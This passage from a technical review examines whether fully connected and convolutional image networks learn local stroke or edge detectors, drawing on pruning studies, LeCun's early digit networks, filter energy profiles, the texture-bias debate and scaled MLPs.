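Redman and colleagues used a similar network with two hidden layers. They measured the width of the masks by fitting a bell curve to the displacements between surviving pixels, rather than judging the masks by eye. For example, in one dimension, if a unit is connected to pixels 4, 5 and 6, the distances between pixels are 1, 1 and 2. If it is connected to pixels 4, 15 and 27, the distances are 11, 12 and 23, so the curve is much wider.

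By this measure, pruning 97.2% of the weights over ten rounds gave narrower masks than pruning that many at once. Removing weights at random did not produce compact masks, so having few connections isn't enough to make a unit local.

The team then repeated the pruning on a Gaussian copy of the photographs, with the same averages and covariances but no higher-order statistics. The masks were much wider and showed no obvious structure. This agrees with the synthetic experiments, but here the copy matches the original less closely. Redman and colleagues estimated the covariances separately for each class and colour channel, from about 100 images each, which is too few to determine all the covariances of 1,024 pixels. Separate estimates also leave out how the colours vary together. Some of the difference in the masks could therefore be due to these flaws in the copy.

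### Does pruning select for non-Gaussian sums?

To explain why removing small weights leaves compact groups, Redman and colleagues propose a feedback loop. They suggest that each round of pruning makes the units' weighted sums less Gaussian, which favours local weights in the next round of training, and that these local weights make the sums less Gaussian still. The kurtosis of the sums did rise almost steadily from round to round. It rose less when they did all the pruning at once and didn't rise noticeably when they pruned at random.

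They also scored each weight by the relative change in the kurtosis of the unit's sum if that weight alone were missing. A rise from 4.0 to 4.2, for example, gives a score of 0.05. A positive score means that removing the weight makes the sum less Gaussian. On average, weights had a negative score until shortly before the procedure pruned them. Those pruned in the eighth round had clearly negative scores up to the sixth round and a positive score after the seventh.

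The timing is striking, but it doesn't establish whether higher kurtosis makes the weights local or local weights raise the kurtosis. An edge detector gives a value near zero for most photographs and a large one for a few, so its sum has a high kurtosis simply because it detects edges. Local weights could therefore raise the kurtosis even if kurtosis had no influence on which weights survive pruning. A more direct test would be to prune by this score instead of by size and see whether the masks become local. Redman and colleagues suggest using the score in new pruning methods and acknowledge that they have not fully proved their hypothesis.

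The condition that Lufkin and colleagues derived requires the kurtosis of single pixel values to be below that of a bell curve. Redman and colleagues found kurtosis above that of a bell curve in the pruned networks, but they measured it on the weighted sums of hidden units. They note the apparent contradiction and suggest that the randomness of ordinary training on large image collections may be responsible. In Ingrosso and Goldt's synthetic images, where pixel values cluster near two levels, the kurtosis of the sums fell as the units became local, so the sums in the two studies moved away from a bell curve in opposite directions.

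### A penalty that removes weights during training

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) trained fully connected networks with β-LASSO, a variant of the L1 penalty that removes weights during training, whereas pruning removes them between training runs. The networks learned local connections and reached 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best result for a fully connected network at the time. They also reached 94.07% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, whose digits are printed rather than handwritten.

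*Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) reports a later experiment based on Neyshabur's, in which the fully connected counterpart of a small convolutional network with 64 filters has about 75 million parameters. By comparison, a network with 784 input pixels and 800 hidden units has fewer than a million.

An L1 penalty does not depend on pixel position, so the local arrangement of connections in Neyshabur's networks must again come from the images. The same is true of pruning by weight size. Both methods favor few connections, and the statistics of photographs cause those few to lie close together.

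### Centred digits

These results may not carry over to MNIST. In the synthetic images, every position is equivalent, so the average image of each class is a uniform grey and cannot serve as a whole-image template. The experiments therefore test only whether a unit's weights become local or wave-like. In MNIST, the average image of each digit has a recognisable shape, which a linear classifier uses well. If a digit network also learns from simple statistics first, it could classify most images correctly using averages and covariances, and would then have little error left to correct by learning higher-order statistics. This may be one reason why ordinary digit networks learn so few clean stroke detectors, but it is an extrapolation from the synthetic task.

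However, local units do not require equivalent positions. The stroke-like units that appeared with bent digits and with dropout came from networks trained on centred digits, and the bilinear networks that learned edge detectors for clothing also used centred images.

The kurtosis condition is hard to apply to digits. If a pixel is either blank or fully inked, and has ink in a fraction p of the images, its excess kurtosis is

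1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

The excess kurtosis is −2 for a pixel inked in half of the images and about 5 for one inked in 10% of them. It is negative only for pixels inked in between about 21% and 79% of images, which probably includes many in the middle of the drawing area but not those near its edge. The theory assumes that all pixels have the same distribution, so it makes no definite prediction here. If it were applied to each pixel separately, it would predict local units in the centre and global ones further out.

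*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that fully connected MNIST networks learned faster and became more accurate over the first rounds of pruning, and still matched the original network with 3.6% of their weights. If pruning removed weights evenly, each first-layer unit would keep about 28 of its 784 input pixels, enough for a short stroke or for a thin scatter of points over the whole digit. When the pruned networks were given new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall with 21.1% of the weights remaining, compared with 2.9% for the original starting weights, so the starting weights mattered as well as the choice of connections.

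These accuracies don't show the shape of the masks, and published pictures of MNIST masks are hard to find. According to Redman and colleagues, shallow networks trained on ImageNet32 are the only setting where researchers have characterised well what iterative pruning finds. The size of the training set isn't enough to predict the result on digits either. MNIST has about as many images as 5% of ImageNet32, but it has 6,000 per class, compared with about 64 in that subset.

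Random masks confined to the inked area are a fairer baseline for MNIST masks than random masks over the whole image. Weights can be useful only where there is ink, so pruning should concentrate connections in the central 20 × 20 box whatever the units detect. The horizontal offset between two randomly chosen pixels (positive to the right, negative to the left) has a standard deviation of 11.4 pixels in the full 28 × 28 image and 8.2 in the central box. The measured width of a mask could therefore fall by more than a quarter even if no unit detects strokes.

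## Comparison with convolutional networks

Each first-layer unit in a convolutional network takes input from only a small patch of the image, whatever images the network trains on. Comparing such a network with a fully connected one can therefore show how much small receptive fields matter for recognising digits.

### Five networks on 480 small digits

LeCun compared five networks in a 1989 report, *Generalization and Network Design Strategies*. He trained them on 320 images of 16 × 16 pixels and tested them on another 160. A statistics textbook's chapter, *Neural Networks*, reproduces the results.

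| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Free parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | 12 units, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | 64 units with local patches, then 16 units with local patches | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | Two maps of 64 units with shared weights, then 16 units with local patches | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
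| Net-5 | Two maps of 64 units, then four maps of 16 units, all with shared weights | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

A map is a group of units that apply the same filter at different positions. In Net-3, Net-4 and Net-5, each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and neighbouring patches start two pixels apart. Each unit in the second hidden layer takes input from a patch of 5 × 5 units in the first.

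Net-4 has more connections than Net-3 but fewer free parameters because it shares weights. Its first hidden layer has 128 units, each with nine weights and a bias, for a total of 1,280 connections. The 64 units in each of its two maps share the same nine weights but keep their own biases, so the layer has only 2 × 9 + 128 = 146 free parameters.

All five networks classified every training image correctly, so the table's differences are only in accuracy on new images. Net-2 adds a hidden layer to Net-1 and raises accuracy by seven points. Net-3 replaces full connections with local ones, which adds only 1.5 points, or between two and three of the 160 test images. Sharing weights in one layer then cuts the error from 11.5% to 6.0%, and sharing them in both cuts it to 1.6%.

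Each network differs from the previous one in more than one way, though. Net-3 has 80 hidden units in two layers where Net-2 has 12 in one, so the extra units or depth might account for Net-3's small advantage. Net-4 has twice as many first-layer units as Net-3, and Net-5 has four times as many second-layer units as Net-4. A cleaner test of weight sharing would compare Net-4 with a network that has the same 2,266 connections but a separate weight for each.

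### A test of shifted digits

The way LeCun made the images helps explain the large effect of weight sharing. He placed 12 drawings of each digit, each 13 pixels wide, at four neighbouring horizontal positions in a 16-pixel-wide frame. This gave 48 images per digit, from which he chose 32 at random for training.

Most test images are therefore shifted copies of drawings in the training set. For a given test image, the chance that all three of its copies also ended up in the test set is

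(15/47) × (14/46) × (13/45) ≈ 0.028

About 97% of the test images have at least one copy in the training set, shifted by one to three pixels. The fully connected Net-2 still misclassified 13% of the test images, while Net-5 misclassified 1.6%. Because of these copies, the comparison largely tests how well a network recognises a familiar drawing after a small sideways shift, and is weaker evidence of how well the networks would cope with new handwriting.

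A fully connected network has difficulty with such shifts because each of its weights applies to only one pixel. For the line detector described near the start, moving a thin line down by one pixel changes the weighted sum from 8 to −4. A convolutional network has another unit with the same weights at the new position.

A row of six pixels shows what happens. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and ReLU then removes negative values:

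| Pixels | Filter output | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

In a convolutional layer, moving the ink one pixel to the right moves the response one place to the right, a property called equivariance. This alone doesn't guarantee invariance, which would mean that the network's final answer stays the same. For example, suppose the response is 1 at the second place and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer has a weight of 3 on the second place and 0 on the others. When the ink moves, the next layer's sum drops from 3 to 0.

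Adding up the responses from all positions would remove this dependence, because both rows contain a single 1. But it would also discard the position of each feature, which helps distinguish a 9, with a loop above a straight stroke, from a 6, with a similar loop below one.

Skipping positions weakens even the equivariance. If the filter starts at every second pixel, only the first, third and fifth outputs remain, so the two rows give 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0. The shift now makes a response appear instead of moving it. LeCun's networks skip positions in this way, and their units have separate biases, so shifting the input by one pixel doesn't simply shift their maps. Consistent with this, LeCun and Bengio's *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series* claims only some degree of shift invariance for convolutional networks.

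The later layers therefore have to learn part of the tolerance to shifts from examples. This is probably easier than in a fully connected network, because a shifted stroke produces a similar response in the earlier layers, at a different position.

### Thousands of digits instead of hundreds

The advantage of convolution shrinks when the digits are already aligned and the training set is large. Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, took 40,000 digits from bank cheques and scaled them to 15 × 24 pixels. They kept 4,000 for testing and used training sets of 100 to 35,200.

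They compared three designs, each with two hidden layers:

- The global network had 150 and 50 fully connected hidden units, with 62,210 free parameters in total.
- The local network had 540 first-layer units, each receiving a patch of 5 × 8 pixels, and 100 fully connected units after them. It had 77,250 free parameters.
- The shared network also had 540 local units in its first layer, but with shared weights, and 102 local units with shared weights in its second. It had only 4,857 free parameters.

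Martin and Pittman found that local connections and shared weights improved accuracy on new digits only slightly, and mainly with small training sets. They found the same for letters. This fits the theoretical finding that fully connected networks can need extra training examples, and it suggests that a few thousand digits provide much of the extra data they need.

Their tests left little room for one design to do much better than another. The best networks had an error rate of about 4%, and a person who classified the same test images got 3.4% of them wrong, because the program that cut the digits out of the cheques sometimes damaged them. The researchers also stopped training when the error on the training images reached 2% to 3%. Longer training on cleaner images might have shown a clearer difference between the designs.

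Still, a network whose first-layer units each see the whole digit classified aligned digits about as well as one whose first-layer units each see a ninth of it. We can therefore again infer little about the hidden units from accuracy.

### Filters on digits

The designer of a convolutional network fixes the size of its filters, but training determines their weights. Depending on those weights, a 3 × 3 filter could respond to a blob, a line, an edge or the average brightness of its patch.

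Martin and Pittman trained digit networks with shared weights and found filters that appeared to be oriented line and edge detectors. They judged this by eye, and they show the weights of four units trained on digits and four trained on letters. The patch sizes and the steps between patches imply 54 positions and therefore ten different filters in the first layer, so the pictures cover less than half of the digit network's filters.

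These pictures are the closest thing to the stroke detectors that many people expect in digit networks. But the network's first layer could not have learned anything larger, since each patch covers only a third of the digit's width and height. The pictures support the claim that lines and edges are useful parts for recognising digits, but they don't show that a network whose first-layer units take the whole image as input would learn the same parts.

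### Do networks need their first-layer filters?

In networks for photographs, the first-layer filters are very consistent from one network to another. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured this with what they call an energy profile:

eᵢ² = (1/K) × Σₖ (wₖ·uᵢ)²

Here w₁ to w_K are the filters, and each uᵢ is a principal component of the image patches. For photographs, these components range from smooth patterns to fine alternations of light and dark. The profile gives the filters' average sensitivity to each pattern.

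Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and measured how sensitive its filters were to patterns of different fineness. The sensitivity profiles of the trained networks had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, but about −0.13 with the profiles of the starting weights. ResNet18, which has a different architecture, produced a profile that had a correlation of 0.87 with VGG11's. In both architectures, the trained filters were most sensitive to patterns of intermediate fineness.

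An obvious explanation is that such filters are the best ones for recognising objects. Two experiments contradict it:

- The researchers fixed the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. In deep networks, this hardly changed the accuracy.
- They gave the training images random labels, so that no filter could help to recognise a real class. The profile on CIFAR-10 still had a correlation of 0.90 with the profile from true labels.

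The first experiment matters for any argument based on pictures of weights. Even if training always produces a certain kind of filter, the network may not need it, because later layers can adapt to other filters.

To explain the consistency, Chowers and Weiss analysed a simplified network without activation functions. After t steps of size η, its sensitivity to a pattern is proportional to

|1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ| / λ

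where λ measures how strongly the pattern varies in the images. Suppose smooth patterns have λ = 2, fine patterns have λ = 0.5, and η = 0.1:

| Pattern | After 1 step | After 20 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, λ = 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fine, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

The filters first become sensitive to the patterns that vary most, and then to the others. In the limit, their sensitivity is inversely proportional to λ, so every pattern contributes equally to the output. This is called whitening, and it removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Real networks stop well before this limit. The correlation between pixels ten apart was above 0.5 in their input images and around 0.2 after the learned first layer. The formula matched the profiles of ordinary networks, with correlations of 0.9 or more.

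Two sets of filters can have the same energy profile even if the individual filters have different shapes. For example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same profile as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), although each filter in the first pair uses one pixel and each in the second uses two. A consistent profile across networks therefore doesn't show that they all learn the same edge detectors.

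The analysis also assumes that the class labels are uncorrelated with each pattern's strength in a patch, which suits small patches much better than whole digits. Chowers and Weiss found this nearly true of photographs, where a patch of 3 × 3 pixels reveals almost nothing about the object. When they relabelled images by the strength of one pattern, true and random labels no longer produced similar profiles.

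A fully connected unit receives every pixel of a centred digit, and simple sums of those pixels are quite informative about the class, as the 88% accuracy of a linear classifier shows. The labels should therefore influence the unit from the start of training. This may be one reason first-layer weights can look digit-like in a linear classifier, whereas convolutional filters look much the same across tasks. This is a conjecture, because neither the formula nor the experiments cover digits.

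### How later layers combine lines

The view that convolutional networks build up objects from parts comes mostly from research on photographs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) was one of the early papers to visualise what the networks' deeper units respond to. Later, researchers writing in *Distill* studied the weights between units in InceptionV1 and traced its curve detectors back to line detectors in earlier layers.

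A simplified circuit shows how lines can make a curve. Suppose the first layer has three maps, which detect vertical, diagonal and horizontal lines, and a second-layer unit should detect the upper left part of a circle. Followed from its lower left end, this curve starts out vertical, leans over to the right and ends up horizontal. So the unit needs three weights of +1:

- one on the vertical map, at the lower left of its patch
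- one on the diagonal map, at the centre
- one on the horizontal map, at the upper right

With a bias of −2, the unit becomes active only if all three lines are present in the right places.

| Shape in the patch | Matching lines | Sum with bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left part of a circle | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right part of a circle | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Straight diagonal line | 1 | −1 | 0 |
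| Straight vertical line on the left | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The lower right part of a circle contains the same three kinds of line, but its horizontal end is at the lower left and its vertical end is at the upper right, so only the diagonal line at the centre matches. The curve detector depends on how the lines are arranged as well as on which lines are present, although the unit is still shared across positions. A real curve detector would also have many smaller weights, including negative ones for lines that don't belong to the curve.

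A fully connected network could have the same weights, but as LeCun and colleagues predicted, it would need duplicate line detectors at every position where a curve might occur. Each duplicate would learn only from images with a line at that position, whereas in a convolutional network, every line in every image helps train the same few filters.

There is less evidence for such a hierarchy in digit networks. Martin and Pittman's pictures show only the first layer. LeCun and colleagues' account of endpoints and corners combining into a 7 explains why they chose the design, but doesn't show what any particular unit learned. Small images also leave little room for intermediate stages. In Net-5, a unit in the second hidden layer takes input from a 5 × 5 block of first-layer units, whose 3-pixel-wide patches start two pixels apart. Its receptive field is therefore 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 pixels wide. This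 covers nearly half the area of the 16 × 16 image, and the next layer is already the output.

### Convolutional layers that see the whole digit

The contrast between local units and whole-digit templates applies mainly to the early layers of a convolutional network. In LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, each unit in the last convolutional layer receives signals from the entire image. That layer has 48,120 trainable parameters and the fully connected layer after it has 10,164, so about 97% of the network's 60,000 parameters belong to units whose input covers the whole image.

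Late units in a convolutional network receive the responses of earlier filters instead of raw pixels. A late unit could respond to one complete digit and so be a template made of features. If the strokes of a 3 vary slightly in position, earlier layers can absorb some of that variation, so the late unit may need fewer versions of the digit than a template made of pixels would. A late unit could also be a distributed feature. Fully connected layers allow both possibilities too.

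One version of LeNet-5 contains templates by design. The layer before the output has 84 units, one for each pixel of a 7 × 12 picture of a digit. Each output unit stores 84 values that form a stylised picture of its digit, and responds according to how closely the activities of the 84 units match them. The designers drew these target pictures by hand, so the pictures are not evidence of what training produces. But the design shows that edge filters and whole-digit templates can work together in one network.

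Net-5's output layer can be read similarly. Each digit has 64 weights, one for each unit in four 4 × 4 maps. Together, these weights determine which features count toward the digit in each part of the image, much as a linear classifier's weights determine which inked pixels count toward it.

### Photographs cut into pieces

Convolutional networks for photographs don't always make much use of the whole image, even though their last layers could. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports good results from classifiers that process small patches separately and add up the evidence for each class. Such a classifier ignores how the patches are arranged, so it can recognise a dog from fur and an ear wherever the ear is.

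In the same year, Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made images that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks tended to classify these images by texture, whereas people tended to classify them by shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so the networks received more texture than shape. The textures also contained parts of the outlines of the objects they came from. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

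Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disturbs the object's overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed away fine detail but kept most edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three convolutional networks retained.

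| | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |

They conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, so better training alone made that network much less dependent on intact parts. EfficientNet remained very dependent on them, which suggests that architecture matters too.

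The columns are not directly comparable because the changes differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues checked them on 800 images and found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while shuffling 6 × 6 pieces left about 18% of the shape. The loss from shuffling may be larger partly because shuffling is the harsher change, and the borders between shuffled pieces also add new edges. The results are better evidence against a built-in texture bias than for an exact ranking.

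Both sides of this dispute agree with Brendel and Bethge that a ResNet50 with basic training can't depend mainly on templates for whole objects, because it keeps 83% of its accuracy when nine large pieces of the image are rearranged.

Digits are a different case because they have hardly any texture or colour, and their classes differ in the arrangement of similar strokes. Burgert and colleagues found that the features a network relies on depend on its training images. The same architecture relied more on texture for aerial photographs and more on colour for several kinds of medical image.

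Shuffling the pieces of digits wouldn't show whether a fully connected network had learned whole-digit templates or local strokes, because it would disrupt both the templates and any stroke detectors tied to fixed pixels.

### Fully connected networks for photographs

If enough training examples can replace the built-in advantages of convolution, large fully connected networks should catch up with convolutional ones on photographs as well. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) tested this with networks that receive all 12,288 colour values of an image (64 × 64 × 3) at once.

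Without extra data, the better of the two designs reached 58.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes through the unaltered training images, and 75.4% after 5,000 passes with flipped, cropped and blended images. A ResNet18, a convolutional network of moderate size, reached 93.2%. Neyshabur's fully connected networks, which learned local connections through a penalty on their weights, had already reached 85.19%. Removing connections therefore seems to have helped more on this task than altering the images, though the training methods also differed in other ways.

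Bachmann and colleagues then trained a larger network on ImageNet21k, a collection of about 12 million photographs in 11,000 classes, and adapted it to each smaller task.

| Task | Fully connected, trained first on ImageNet21k | ResNet18, trained on the task alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet | 43.3% | 69.7% |

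On the first three tasks, the fully connected network matched or beat the convolutional one. The comparison heavily favours the fully connected network, because ResNet18 was not trained on the 12 million extra photographs. On ImageNet, the fully connected network remained well behind. Bachmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the distinctions between classes are finer and the images were reduced in size. Their ResNet18 was given images at the original size.

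Altered images were important even with this much data. Leaving them out of the first stage of training reduced the accuracy of a smaller version of the network on CIFAR-10 from 91.5% to 69.9%. In the digit networks of Sato and colleagues, altered images lowered the error and seemed to make the first-layer units more local. The accuracies on photographs are consistent with a similar change in the units but can't confirm it, because a network could also improve by learning better global features.

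Pictures of the first-layer weights would need more careful interpretation in these networks than in a small digit network. The first layer here is a linear embedding, which turns the pixels into about a thousand weighted sums without an activation function. The next layer mixes those sums again before any unit applies ReLU. If two embedding units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, for example, half their sum is x₁, so the next layer can detect a single pixel using two units that each cover both. Normalisation between the layers complicates the calculation, but wide weights in the embedding still don't rule out local detectors in the next layer.
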